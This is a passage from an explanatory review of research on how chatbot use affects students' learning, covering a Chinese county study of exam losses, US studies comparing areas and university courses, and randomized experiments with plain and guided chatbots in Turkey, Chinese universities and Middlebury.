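A simpler regression compares new users partly with students who started using AI earlier. If the earlier users' scores are still falling, the new users' losses look smaller than they are. In this study, the simpler regression gives an average loss of 10.4% over all the months after students started, compared with 13.5% from the better method. Both give a loss of 20% for six to ten months after starting.

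### Homework improved while exam scores fell

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their monthly exam scores were 20% lower than they would otherwise have been, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 21%. Their homework scores were 18% higher, and the average time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45.

Exam scores fell gradually over about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students needed time to learn how to use chatbots for homework, and that gaps in their knowledge built up as they did more homework with them.

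The 20% loss equals 1.4 SD of students' average score across subjects. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD. The mathematics figure is easier to compare with other research, which usually measures one subject at a time. On PISA's scale, 0.84 SD would be about 84 points, three times the 28-point gap for daily drafting.

The losses varied widely between subjects and students.

| Subject or group | Loss in monthly exams |
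|---|---|
| Chinese | 9% |
| English | 17% |
| Science and mathematics | 22% |
| Social sciences | 27% |
| Upper secondary students | 17% |
| Lower secondary students | 24% |
| Girls | 18% |
| Boys | 22% |
| Lowest third in September 2022 | 16% |
| Highest third in September 2022 | 24% |
| AI use of up to one hour a week | 5% |
| AI use of five hours or more a week | 30% |

Strong students lose more points than weak students partly because they have more points to lose. As a share of their earlier scores, the losses are probably closer to 22% for strong students and 18% for weak ones. Boys lose more than girls mostly because they spend more hours using AI.

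The difference between light and heavy users is better evidence than the relationship between frequency of use and scores in PISA, because heavy users are compared with their own earlier scores. But students reported their weekly hours only once, in June 2025, and some had started using AI more than two years before. By then, students whose scores had already fallen for another reason may have turned to AI more often. If so, the comparison exaggerates the harm from heavy use.

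The losses also shrank over time. Exam scores for students who had been using AI for five months were down about 25% in early 2023 but 16% in June 2025. The loss shrank by a similar amount among students who had started in October 2022, so the improvement doesn't just come from different students taking up AI. Students or teachers may have adapted.

### The smaller average loss in entrance exams

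Students in the county also take two entrance exams, the Zhongkao for senior high school at the end of grade 9 and the Gaokao for university at the end of grade 12. Outside experts write and grade these exams, which cover several years of material. Students have a strong incentive to try hard on them.

Two sets of results have caused confusion: the average loss in exam scores among all AI users in June 2025, and the loss among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier.

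| Students and method | Zhongkao | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|
| All users, adjusted for earlier scores | −5% | −5% |
| All users, difference-in-differences | −7% | −7% |
| Users for two years or more, difference-in-differences | −24% | −18% |
| Users for two years or more, regression | −23% | −14% |

Riley (2026) wrote in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* that overall student performance on the high school entrance exam had fallen by 24% by June 2025, but that figure applies only to the earliest AI users. The average loss among all users was less than a third as large, and about a fifth of students didn't use AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes also gives the 18% and 24% figures without saying that they apply only to the earliest users.

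Strömberg and colleagues attribute the slower decline to what the exams cover. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the material for the June entrance exam, while a monthly exam tests recent lessons. If this explanation is right, most users' entrance-exam results will get worse the longer they use AI.

The evidence on entrance exams is weaker than the evidence on monthly exams. Each student took the relevant entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to use the student's last monthly exam before starting to use AI as the baseline. They also couldn't check whether users and non-users had been on parallel trends. Some students do well on monthly tests of recent lessons but badly on exams that cover several years of work. If such students were more likely to take up AI, the estimate would exaggerate the harm.

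The two-year figures come from students who started by June 2023, when AI use in the county was still rare and Doubao, later one of its most popular chatbots, had not yet come out. These early users also lost more in their first five months than later users did. Their larger losses in the entrance exams may reflect when they started and who they were, as well as how long they had used AI.

### How much homework did chatbots do?

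Students who don't use AI generally spend at least 50 minutes on an assignment, and those who spend longer score higher on both homework and exams. More than half of AI users finish in 20 to 50 minutes, and they score very high on homework but very low on exams. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that these students have AI do the work.

An average of less than 50 minutes counts as homework outsourcing, and less than 45 minutes counts as full outsourcing. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% were outsourcing and 50% were fully outsourcing. The share of all students who were fully outsourcing was below 40%, because about 20% never used AI and newer users outsourced less. Riley's earlier essay, *The 50 Percent Problem*, incorrectly applies the 50% figure to all students.

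AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment had about the same exam scores as non-users who took as long. Their homework scores were higher, which suggests they did use AI for it. Their exam scores had been close to average before they started using AI, so they don't seem to have been unusually strong students.

Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued from this result that AI users do as well as or better than other students once study time is held constant. But using AI reduced most users' study time, so holding it constant leaves out much of the harm. The result suggests that AI doesn't necessarily harm students who keep doing the work, but few users did so for long. Strömberg told Riley that, among students who had used AI for more than five months, only four ever spent more than 65 minutes on homework.

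The time records are also limited because they measure how long an assignment was open, not how long the student worked on it. A student could get the answers from a chatbot and leave the page open. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, lists this indirect measure among the study's weaknesses, along with self-reported AI use and the paper's limited information about the quality of the exams.

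Lost homework time probably can't explain the whole fall in exam scores. Students lost 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of the time they spend in class and on their main homework, while exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues reply that students learn more per hour from practice questions than from most other kinds of study. Students may also learn less in class if they haven't done the homework, and they may outsource weekday assignments that the platform doesn't record.

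### Did students remember when they started?

The analysis depends on when students say they started using AI, and some were recalling a month more than two years earlier. If many students gave a date that was too late, their scores would start to fall before the reported date. For example, if one in five gave a date three months too late, the users' average would already be down by about a point in the month before the reported start. Strömberg and colleagues found no such decline. Before the reported start, future users scored about 0.2% higher than other students, and the difference hardly changed.

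Start dates that were too early would make the decline look slower than it was, but would have less effect on the estimated loss after six to ten months. A student might also date the start of her AI use to when she remembers her grades getting worse. The two would then appear to coincide, and finding no decline before the reported date wouldn't reveal the mistake. Looking up the registration date should prevent this, but the researchers couldn't see whether students had done so.

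The earliest reported start dates are hard to explain. Scores for students who reported starting in October 2022 were already down about 25% in early 2023. But ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022 and was not officially available in China, although some students reached it through a VPN. These students may have counted an older homework app as AI or given a date that was too early. But if they started in January 2023, their scores must have fallen much faster than those of later users. Too few students reported starting this early to account for the overall result, but the two-year entrance-exam estimates depend much more on early users.

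### Setbacks that could cause both

Demombynes notes that a setback could both lead a student to take up AI and lower her scores. His example is parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their children's results tend to drop sharply, and a child with no parent at home to help might well turn to a chatbot. He thinks such events probably played only a minor role, but that the true effect of AI could be somewhat smaller than 20%.

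Large falls in exam scores were extremely rare among students who weren't using AI. Setbacks could therefore explain a 20% average fall only if many students who started using AI had them and almost no one else did.

The timing of AI adoption also makes personal setbacks a less likely explanation for the drop in scores. Many students started in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Some may have had setbacks that month, but so many probably started at once because of the new model. Five months later, the scores of students who had started then were down 16%.

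### Effects on classmates

Difference-in-differences estimates can also be biased if AI use affects the students who don't use it. If users distract their classmates, the non-users' scores will fall too, and the comparison will understate the harm. Teachers might also respond to falling results by writing easier exams.

Strömberg and colleagues checked whether non-users' scores fell as more of their classmates took up AI. They estimate that going from no users in a class to all users would lower a non-user's score by 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Large effects on classmates are therefore unlikely.

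The study also covered county-wide exams, in which students in the same grade at different schools answer the same questions, so a teacher can't make them easier for one class. The loss on these exams was about 23%, slightly more than on the ordinary monthly exams. This result and the entrance exam results make it unlikely that the fall comes from how individual teachers set or marked their tests.

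### An unusually large effect

Demombynes calls a loss of 1.4 SD extraordinarily large by the standards of education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Riley notes that American students lost an estimated 0.25 SD in mathematics and 0.13 SD in reading during the pandemic, but cautions that the comparison is far from exact.

Strömberg and colleagues say that the loss looks larger in standard deviations because they average each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel out, so these averages vary less than scores in a single subject. Measured against the spread within subjects, the loss is about half as large. They also point out that students in a Turkish experiment scored 17% lower on a mathematics exam after practising with a chatbot. But percentages depend on how a test is marked. A fall of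 5 marks is 17% of an average of 30 but 6% of an average of 80.

Averaging does reduce the spread, but not usually by half. If all subjects have the same SD, then

(SD of the average ÷ SD of one subject)² = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × r

where k is the number of subjects and r is the average correlation between them. With seven subjects, the SD of the average is half that of one subject only if r is about 0.12. This would mean that students who are good at physics are barely more likely than others to be good at mathematics. If r were 0.6, which would be more typical of school subjects, the SD of the average would be about 80% of that of one subject, and a 20% loss would be about 0.85 SD.

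Differences in exam difficulty from month to month could explain some of the low correlation, because they spread out the scores in each subject. But the entrance exams show much the same pattern, and all students in a grade take those at the same time.

### Unusually regular records

The exam records are also surprisingly complete. The 8,466 students with three years of results have 253,980 monthly averages between them, exactly 30 each. None of them seems to have missed a month of exams, even though Covid spread through China in the first winter. Yet 125 have no entrance-exam score. Strömberg and colleagues may have left out students with missing results or filled in the gaps, but they don't describe doing either.

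Scores also changed very little among students who weren't using AI. The researchers compared each such student's score in one month with that student's average about seven to eleven months later, and the score fell by 12 points or more in only four of 212,370 comparisons. This is strange, because among thousands of teenagers, more than a handful should have had a serious illness, a death in the family or parents who moved away. If such events often cause large drops, as Demombynes says, those drops are missing from the records.

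Students copied from each other long before chatbots, and those who did could have finished their homework quickly and still scored well. But there is almost no sign of such students in the county's records among those who didn't use AI. The figures are averages over several assignments, which would hide occasional copying, but habitual copying should still show up.

None of this proves that the records are wrong, and some of it may come from how the bureau prepared them. But the researchers' best argument against setbacks depends on how stable scores normally are, so it matters whether that stability is real. Independent researchers could check this by examining the original exam results, including absences. Strömberg has shared the figures behind some of the charts with Riley, but they can't settle the question because they group students together.

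### Criticism and replication

PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* dates the paper to 2 June 2026 and its public release to 23 June. Strömberg and colleagues also published it as a discussion paper with the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. The paper became widely known in August, when *The Economist* charted its results.

Most published reactions have been favourable. Demombynes calls the study careful and rigorous, and three education researchers reviewed its methods positively at Riley's request. The main criticisms concern setbacks, self-reported AI use and the measurement of homework time. No revised version, replication or formal rebuttal appears to have come out in English by early December 2026.

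The results from this county may also not apply elsewhere. Its students have 35 hours of class a week and another seven to nine hours of main homework, in classes of 50 to 60. If they do most of their practice in homework, having AI do it could reduce their learning more than it would for students who practise mainly in class.

Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2025, AI had lowered the average exam score of all students in the county, including non-users, by 9.9%. In mathematics, that is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, or about 40 PISA points. The average science score in OECD countries fell by only 3 points between 2022 and 2025, so losses as large as the county's are unlikely to have been typical of those countries.

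There is some independent evidence of harm, although it doesn't replicate the Chinese study. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes research on American students' results in supervised exams. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems, which chatbots can easily answer, but not on graphing problems. The researchers couldn't confirm which students had used AI.

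## Did results fall where AI use spread most?

In American high schools, test scores in 2023 and 2024 did not fall where students seemed to use ChatGPT most for schoolwork. That is hard to reconcile with the large losses in the Chinese county. But the American study estimated students' AI use from Google searches, and it could have missed even a large effect if those searches did not reflect actual use well. Studies of universities have better data on where AI could help, but they measure grades, which can rise while students learn less.

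### Comparing places instead of students

If a quarter of the students in a town use chatbots, and using one lowers a student's score by 20 points, the town's average falls by 5 points. Because the average includes every student, the drop is the same whether the best or the worst students chose to use AI.

Places where students use AI a lot may also be richer or have better schools. Researchers can remove lasting differences by comparing each place with itself in another year, but they must then assume parallel trends, meaning that without AI, results would have changed by the same amount in each place. In the United States, the pandemic is the main threat to this assumption, because schools were still recovering from it when ChatGPT came out. If richer areas both recovered faster and took up ChatGPT faster, AI's effect on learning would look better than it is.

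This method also needs a good measure of AI use in each place, and large differences in use between places. If 25% of students use chatbots in one town and 20% in the next, a 20-point loss per user creates a gap of only 1 point between the towns' average scores.

### Using the summer break to measure schoolwork

Researchers have no direct count of how much students in each American city use ChatGPT. The economist Nick Huntington-Klein worked around this in *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance*, released in May 2026. ChatGPT activity dropped when schools closed for the summer, so a bigger drop suggests that more of an area's use was for schoolwork. The measure is

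school-year ratio = average ChatGPT activity in term time ÷ average ChatGPT activity in summer

Activity is the number of Google searches for "chatgpt" relative to all searches in a state or metropolitan area. In the 15 states where the company Similarweb tracks visits to ChatGPT's website, searches and visits rose and fell together, with correlations of about 0.94 or higher. In 2023 and 2024, activity was more than 50% higher in term time than in summer. Summer means 16 June to 15 August, and term time means January to April and mid-September to mid-December. Huntington-Klein left out the weeks when only some schools are open.

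Huntington-Klein related this ratio to state averages on the SAT and ACT, the two main college entrance exams, and to the share of students who met the required standard on 75 other tests. The regression has the form

result = state effect + year effect + b × school-year ratio + everything else

The state effect absorbs whatever stays the same about a state, such as its relative wealth. The year effect absorbs whatever changes for the whole country at once, including part of the pandemic recovery but also any loss that AI caused equally in every state.

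With two years of data, the entrance-exam comparison shows only whether scores fell more in states where the ratio rose more between 2023 and 2024. A state whose students used ChatGPT heavily in both years looks the same as one whose students hardly used it in either. The other tests are more informative because Huntington-Klein could also compare metropolitan areas within the same state.

### Estimates close to zero

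The table shows how results differ when the ratio is 50 percentage points higher (for example, 2.0 instead of 1.5), which is about one standard deviation.

| Test | Difference in results | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High school maths, share meeting the standard | +0.2 points | −0.7 to +1.2 |
| High school English, share meeting the standard | +0.2 points | −0.2 to +0.6 |
| High school science, share meeting the standard | +0.6 points | −0.5 to +1.8 |
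| SAT and ACT total, state average | −0.005 SD | −0.13 to +0.12 |

Some results for single grades are statistically significant, but they are inconsistent. After Huntington-Klein adjusted for each area's population, a higher ratio was associated with better English results in grades 9, 10 and 12 but worse ones in grade 11. AI is unlikely to harm students' English in grade 11 but help it in the grades on either side, so most of these differences are probably due to chance. The shares of students at the bottom and top levels of the tests also hardly changed.

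Huntington-Klein also ran a placebo check on pupils in grades 3 to 8, most of whom were probably too young to use ChatGPT for schoolwork. These pupils' scores rose no faster in areas with a high ratio, to within about 0.02 SD. If those areas had been recovering faster from the pandemic, the scores should have risen faster there.

This check partly eases the concern about the pandemic. A third-grader tested in 2024 was four or five when schools closed in 2020, while an eleventh-grader was in the middle of seventh grade, so their recoveries may have differed. The check also can't show that the ratio measures students' AI use. If the ratio were random, it would be unrelated to the scores of both younger and older students, which is roughly the pattern Huntington-Klein found.

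### What the ratio misses

The ratio depends on the share of ChatGPT use that is for education, not on the amount. Suppose 100 of every million Google searches in one city are for ChatGPT in summer and 150 in term time, and in another city, 200 and 300. Both cities have a ratio of 1.5, although students in the second may use ChatGPT twice as much. In a city where office workers use it heavily all year, the ratio will be low however much students use it.

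College students also raise the ratio, without affecting high-school scores. When comparing metropolitan areas, Huntington-Klein adjusted for the number of college students but not for how much they use AI.

The summer drop disappeared in 2025, though students are unlikely to have given up ChatGPT that year. Huntington-Klein attributes the change to personal use growing much faster than use for work and school, which fell from 47% to 27% of all activity. Adding the 2025 results leaves the overall findings much the same, but they add little evidence because the ratio varied so little that year. The method therefore stopped working just as AI use became normal among students.

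### Could the American study have missed losses as large as China's?

Strömberg and colleagues found that AI users' maths scores in the Chinese county were 0.84 SD lower after six to ten months. To compare this with the American result, we need to know how much lower average scores should be in an area with more AI use.

According to the Pew surveys described earlier, 13% of American teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024, or about 20% over the two years. Take an area with that level of use and a ratio of 1.5. For every 100 searches in summer, it has 50 extra ones in term time. An area with a ratio of 2.0 has 100 extra ones. If the two areas have the same amount of other use, and each student searches equally often, then 40% of students in the second area use ChatGPT for schoolwork. The Chinese effect would give

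difference in average maths scores = (0.40 − 0.20) × (−0.84 SD) = −0.17 SD

On average, 39% of students met the standard in maths. If scores follow a bell curve, lowering the average by 0.17 SD would reduce this to about 33%, a fall of 6.3 percentage points. The American estimate is a rise of 0.2 points, and its confidence interval excludes falls of more than 0.7. On these assumptions, losses as large as China's would have been easy to see.

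But the ratio is a noisy measure of students' AI use, and noise shrinks the estimated effect. If only half of the variation in the ratio reflects real differences in use, the expected fall in results is half as large. The table also shows a loss a quarter as large as the Chinese average, because students in China who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% on their exams, compared with 20% for all users.

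| Share of the variation in the ratio that is real | Expected fall with the Chinese average loss | Expected fall with a quarter of that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

With this sample, Huntington-Klein had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 1.4 points. The study would therefore probably have detected the average Chinese loss if at least about a fifth of the variation in the ratio was real, but it would probably have missed the smaller loss unless nearly all of the variation was real.

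It is uncertain whether the ratio meets even the lower requirement. The state effects remove lasting differences in students' AI use, but not random fluctuations in searches. Huntington-Klein doesn't check the ratio against surveys of students in the same places, which would be the obvious test. The result is decent evidence against losses as large as the Chinese ones in American schools in those years, but not against smaller losses.

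With the Similarweb data, Huntington-Klein can count the extra term-time visits per resident, which avoids one of the ratio's problems. In states where an additional 5% of the population, or about a third of all students, used ChatGPT for education, SAT scores would be an estimated 0.07 SD lower. With only 15 states, the margin of error is about ±0.26 SD.

Even that margin is too narrow, because the calculation treats each extra user as one extra visit a month. If a student who uses ChatGPT for schoolwork visits ten times a month, the same difference in users would mean ten times the difference in visits, and the margin of error would be 2.6 SD. The Similarweb estimate would then be too imprecise to check the Chinese result.

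### Why the American and Chinese results might differ

Timing may explain part of the difference. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2024, AI had lowered the average exam score of all students in the county by only 3.4%, because few used it yet. A year later, the estimated loss was 9.9%. The main American results end in 2024, so they miss the period when most of the county's losses appeared. Losses in China also took about six months to build up, and many American students tested in spring 2024 may not have used ChatGPT for that long.

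Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. College Board's *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging* reports that 84% of American high-school students were using generative AI for schoolwork by the end of the 2025 school year. If each of them had lost 0.84 SD in maths, the national average would have fallen by 0.7 SD, nearly three times the loss that Riley cites for the pandemic. A drop that large would have been obvious without data on Google searches, so the typical American user must have lost far less than the typical user in the Chinese county.

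American students may have used AI less than students in the Chinese county. The 84% includes students who tried it a few times, and in Pew's 2025 survey only 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot. American students may also do more of their practice in class. Or, as Huntington-Klein suggests, the work they used AI to avoid may not have taught them much.

Huntington-Klein also suggests that students make up for lost learning by studying before important tests. This could explain the American result by itself, but it does little to explain the difference from China, where students also did worse on the exams that decide their high school and university.

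Gains for some American students could also have cancelled out losses for others. Huntington-Klein's results for the top and bottom levels are evidence against strong students gaining while weak ones lost. But students of similar ability could still have had different results, for example if one average student asked AI for explanations and another asked it for answers.

Finally, the Chinese estimate may be too high, for the reasons given earlier. If the true loss in maths were about 0.2 SD per user, the two studies would hardly conflict, since the American study would probably not have detected a loss that small.

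### Grades in courses where AI can do the work

University researchers can make a similar comparison between courses. If students use AI to do their work, grades should rise most in courses with a lot of unsupervised, take-home work. They can classify courses from their syllabuses without knowing which students use AI. They must still assume that, without AI, grades would have followed parallel trends in courses with more and less of this work.

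*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) uses data on about 36,000 students at an Israeli university from 2018 to 2024. It compares courses where at least 40% of the grade came from work that AI could help with, such as home exams, with courses where at most 10% did. It also compares each student's grades across both kinds of course, so general ability can't explain the result.

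After ChatGPT's release, grades in the first group rose relative to the other courses, by 1.0 point out of 100 in the first year and 1.5 in the second. The chance of failing fell by 30%. When Hausman and colleagues matched each course to a similar one, the grade gains shrank to about half a point and were no longer clearly different from zero.

These are intention-to-treat effects. If ChatGPT changed only the grades of students who used it, it raised their grades by about 3.5 points in the first year.

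Chirikov found larger changes in more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. He used syllabuses published three months before ChatGPT came out to calculate the share of each course's required tasks that involved writing or coding. The estimated rise in the share of A grades was 13 percentage points larger for a course with only such tasks than for a course with none. The average share of A grades was 44% in 2022. Most of the new A grades would previously have been an A− or a B+. In the average course, 24% of tasks were writing or coding, which implies an extra rise of about 3 points.

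The evidence from a large public university in the American Midwest is weaker. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used records of 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025. They measured the share of each course's grade that came from unsupervised work in 2019, before the pandemic changed how universities assess students.

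During the pandemic, grades in courses graded entirely on unsupervised work fell by 0.06 points on the four-point scale, relative to courses with none. The estimated effect of AI depends on how much of that fall remained after 2022:

effect of AI = 0.01 + 0.06 × share of the pandemic fall that remained

The effect is 0.01 and could easily be chance if none of it remained, but 0.07 and statistically significant if all of it did. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore don't consider the evidence for an effect robust. They also rule out rises of more than 0.11 points, which is less than half the 0.3-point step from a B to a B+.

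They also put the three studies on the same four-point scale.

| Study | Full exposure to AI compared with none | High exposure compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman and colleagues, Israel | not available | +0.04 to +0.10 |
| Chirikov, Texas | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, if the pandemic's effects faded | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, if they lasted | +0.07 | +0.05 |

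The studies define exposure differently, so their numbers are only roughly comparable, and most of the differences between them could be due to chance. Every average effect is smaller than half a step between letter grades. The rise in A grades that Chirikov found is more striking, but in the Midwest the share of A grades in courses with more unsupervised work had been rising since well before ChatGPT.

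### Higher grades without more learning

Suppose homework makes up 60% of a course grade and a supervised exam the other 40%. Before ChatGPT, a student scores 75 on homework and 70 on the exam, for a grade of 73. With ChatGPT, she scores 90 on homework but, having practised less, only 60 on the exam. Her grade rises to 78, even though she scores 10 points lower on the part she does unaided. Grades are the poorest measure of what students can do alone in the courses where AI raises grades most easily.

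To test whether students had learned more, Chirikov separated courses by how much homework counted toward the grade. If students had learned more, they should also have done better in supervised exams, so grades should have risen in both kinds of course. In courses where homework counted for less than about 30% of the grade, full exposure to AI was associated with a rise of only 2 percentage points in A grades, which could be chance. In courses where it counted for more, the rise was about 18 points. This suggests that students used AI to do some of their homework. Another possible explanation is that teachers of homework-heavy courses became more lenient, but Chirikov found no rise in courses with many oral presentations, where AI is less help.

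Hausman and colleagues looked for evidence of learning more directly by following students into their second year. Students who took AI-compatible introductory courses after ChatGPT's release scored 0.9 points higher in later courses where AI could help than students who took such courses before the release. In later courses where AI couldn't help, they scored 0.5 points lower (confidence interval about −1.2 to +0.2). Hausman and colleagues suggest that AI may undermine basic skills. The estimate is too imprecise to establish that, but it provides no evidence that the higher grades came with more learning.

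That comparison also shows how misleading an unadjusted gap can be. Students with AI experience appeared to score 9.2 points lower where AI couldn't help, but adjusting for course traits such as class size and department reduced the gap to 0.4 points.

Stable grades, as in the Midwest, don't show that students are learning as much as before either. Teachers who grade on a curve give the same number of As whatever students know. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that university entrance-test scores predict grades about as well as before in courses with more unsupervised work, relative to other courses. So AI doesn't seem to have much changed which students get the best grades, but all of them could still know less. Students' ratings of how much a course had improved their understanding showed no clear change, though students who rely on a chatbot may not notice what they haven't learned.

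## What happens when chatbot access is assigned at random?

When researchers assign chatbot access at random, students who get it sometimes score lower on later unaided tests than students who don't, and sometimes higher. High-school students in Turkey scored 0.19 standard deviations (SD) lower after practising maths with a plain chatbot, while undergraduates in Vermont scored 0.28 SD higher after using ChatGPT to study an unfamiliar topic. Selection bias can't explain either result. But the Turkish students had the chatbot for at most six hours and the Vermont students for 35 minutes, so neither experiment measured the effect of daily use over a school year.

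### Why a coin toss removes selection bias

If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, motivated students are as likely to land in one group as in the other, and so are students who are ill or short of time. Apart from chance, the two groups would have had the same average score without AI:

E[Y0 | chatbot] = E[Y0 | no chatbot]

When chatbot access is assigned at random, selection bias is zero on average, so the difference in scores between the groups estimates the effect of giving students the chatbot. This holds even if the researcher never measures or considers students' motivation.

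Chance differences between groups shrink as the experiment grows. With n students in each group, the standard error of the difference in means is about √(2/n) SD, so the 95% margin of error is ±0.39 SD with 50 students per group and ±0.12 SD with 500.

School experiments often assign chatbot access to whole classes, because students in the same room would share it. Classmates have the same teacher, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 students from different classes. If 10% of the variation in scores lies between classes, 1,000 students in classes of 25 provide about as much information as 294 students assigned one by one (1,000 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.1)).

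Selection bias can return if students drop out or are excluded after random assignment. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in Munich that randomly assigned 452 programming students but analysed only 275 after exclusions. If struggling students are more likely to give up when they have no chatbot, for instance, the students left in that group will be stronger on average than those who started in it.

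### What a coin toss leaves open

An experiment estimates the average effect on everyone who took part, including students who would never use a chatbot by choice. If a fifth of students became heavy users and lost 0.5 SD while the rest gained 0.1 SD, the average effect would be −0.02 SD, and researchers might conclude that chatbots are harmless.

Researchers also choose the tool and the task. Students may learn well from a chatbot designed not to give answers, but those who want answers can open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab.

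The experiment was also short. A student who uses a chatbot for an hour every school day passes the Turkish students' six hours in just over a week. Longer experiments are difficult because few students will accept a ban that applies to only half of them. For *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, Benedek and Sziklai (2025) randomly chose which students in an operations research course at Corvinus University of Budapest could use AI in classes and exams. They gave extra points to whichever group did worse so that nobody's grade would suffer, but students complained to the media and eventually to Hungary's state secretary for higher education.

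Benedek and Sziklai had planned to compare the groups on a short paper test that everyone would take without AI, but they had to merge the groups for the final exam. They still conclude that uncontrolled AI use leaves students with a poor understanding of the material. That may be true, but it is not an experimental result, because the merger left no separate comparison group.

### Maths practice in Turkey

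Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In autumn 2023 they randomly assigned classrooms in grades 9 to 11 to one of three groups for four 90-minute sessions, KQED reports. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

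All students worked through practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without help. During practice, one group also had GPT Base, a plain chat interface built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. The table compares both groups with the students who had no AI.

| Tool | Practice problems | Unaided exam |
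|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% (−0.19 SD) |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | about the same (−0.01 SD) |

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook. Both tools would have looked worth recommending on practice scores alone.

The 17% loss sounds larger than it was because the exam was hard and average scores were low. The SD that Contractor and Reyes use for their conversion implies that students without AI averaged about 31 out of 100, and students with GPT Base about 26. Strömberg and colleagues found a loss in maths in China that was more than four times as large in SDs. The two findings are compatible, since the Chinese students had used AI for months, but the Turkish experiment doesn't confirm an effect that large.

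Students with GPT Base often asked for the answer and copied it, even when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so the harm from wrong answers may be smaller today, but students who copy correct answers still miss the practice.

The experiment can't show exactly why GPT Tutor did better than GPT Base. GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had input from teachers on how to help with the problems, and either feature could have prevented the loss.

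### Plain and guided ChatGPT in analytics courses

Li, Liu and Ye (2026) found a larger gap between plain and guided chatbots in *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* They randomly assigned tools to 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities, according to *The Answer Machine*, a review of the paper. The comparison group practised with a search engine. The other students used either standard ChatGPT or a version with about 200 words of extra instructions to break problems down, supply background knowledge and never give the final answer.

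Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.1 points higher than the search-engine group during practice but 4.2 points lower on a pen-and-paper exam. They scored 7.7 points lower on multiple-choice and similar questions. Students with the guided version scored 9.2 points higher than the search-engine group on the exam, and the effects lasted in another test weeks later. These differences are in exam points, so they can't be compared directly with the Turkish results, which are in standard deviations.

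Guided students spent about half a minute longer on each problem than students with standard ChatGPT. In the guided group, each extra minute of practice was associated with 4.3 more exam points. Even if the extra time caused those gains, it would explain only about 2 points of the 13-point gap between the two versions. It may explain less, because diligent students probably chose to practise for longer.

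Students who already knew more about the course gained more from the guided version. That could help explain why guidance raised scores here but only prevented a loss in Turkey. A hint is useful to a student who knows enough to take the next step. Exam marks in Turkey averaged around 31 out of 100, so some students there may not have known enough.

### A new topic in 35 minutes

Ordinary ChatGPT helped students in the Middlebury experiment, cited earlier to compare students' reports with their chat logs. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which of two computer labs could use AI in each time slot. The other lab could use the web and a short introductory text, but no AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and nearly all returned about a week later for another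 unaided test and essay.

| Unaided result | Without AI access | With AI access | Difference in SD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the same day | 56.3% | 63.5% | +0.28 (+0.04 to +0.53) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | +0.21 (−0.01 to +0.44) |

The essays students wrote unaided a week later were also better, by 0.24 SD, though that difference could be due to chance too. Few students had looked anything up in between, and nobody had told them there would be a second test.

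Some of the same-day gain may come from cheating. Students with AI access were more likely to cheat on the first test, which could explain about a fifth of the gain. Without the students who admitted to it, the gain drops to 0.15 SD. No one reported cheating in the second session, and the proctors caught nobody, so cheating is less likely to have affected the later result, though that result is less precise.

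The fixed time limit favoured AI because total time stayed the same, and students with access spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. At home, a student who saves 20 minutes on an essay may well spend them on something else. In the Chinese county, students who took up AI cut their homework time by almost a third. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean widespread AI use will raise learning.

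The researchers also compared students by what they did with ChatGPT. The 61% of users who had it explain things or comment on their work still scored 0.24 SD above the group without AI on the test a week later. The 9% who had it do the work handed in essays 1.5 SD better than that group's in the first session, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than that group's. Over the same week, their test scores fell from 0.29 SD above that group's to 0.24 SD below.

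Those 9% were only seven students, so their test scores show very little. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so comparing them by type of use reintroduces selection bias. A student who has a chatbot write her essay may have cared less about the topic from the start. The grouping is uncertain too. In July 2026, Contractor and Reyes classified 32% of users as having AI do the work for them. In the October version, most of that group seems to have moved to a new mixed-use category, which holds 27% of users.

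### A physics tutor and an economics class

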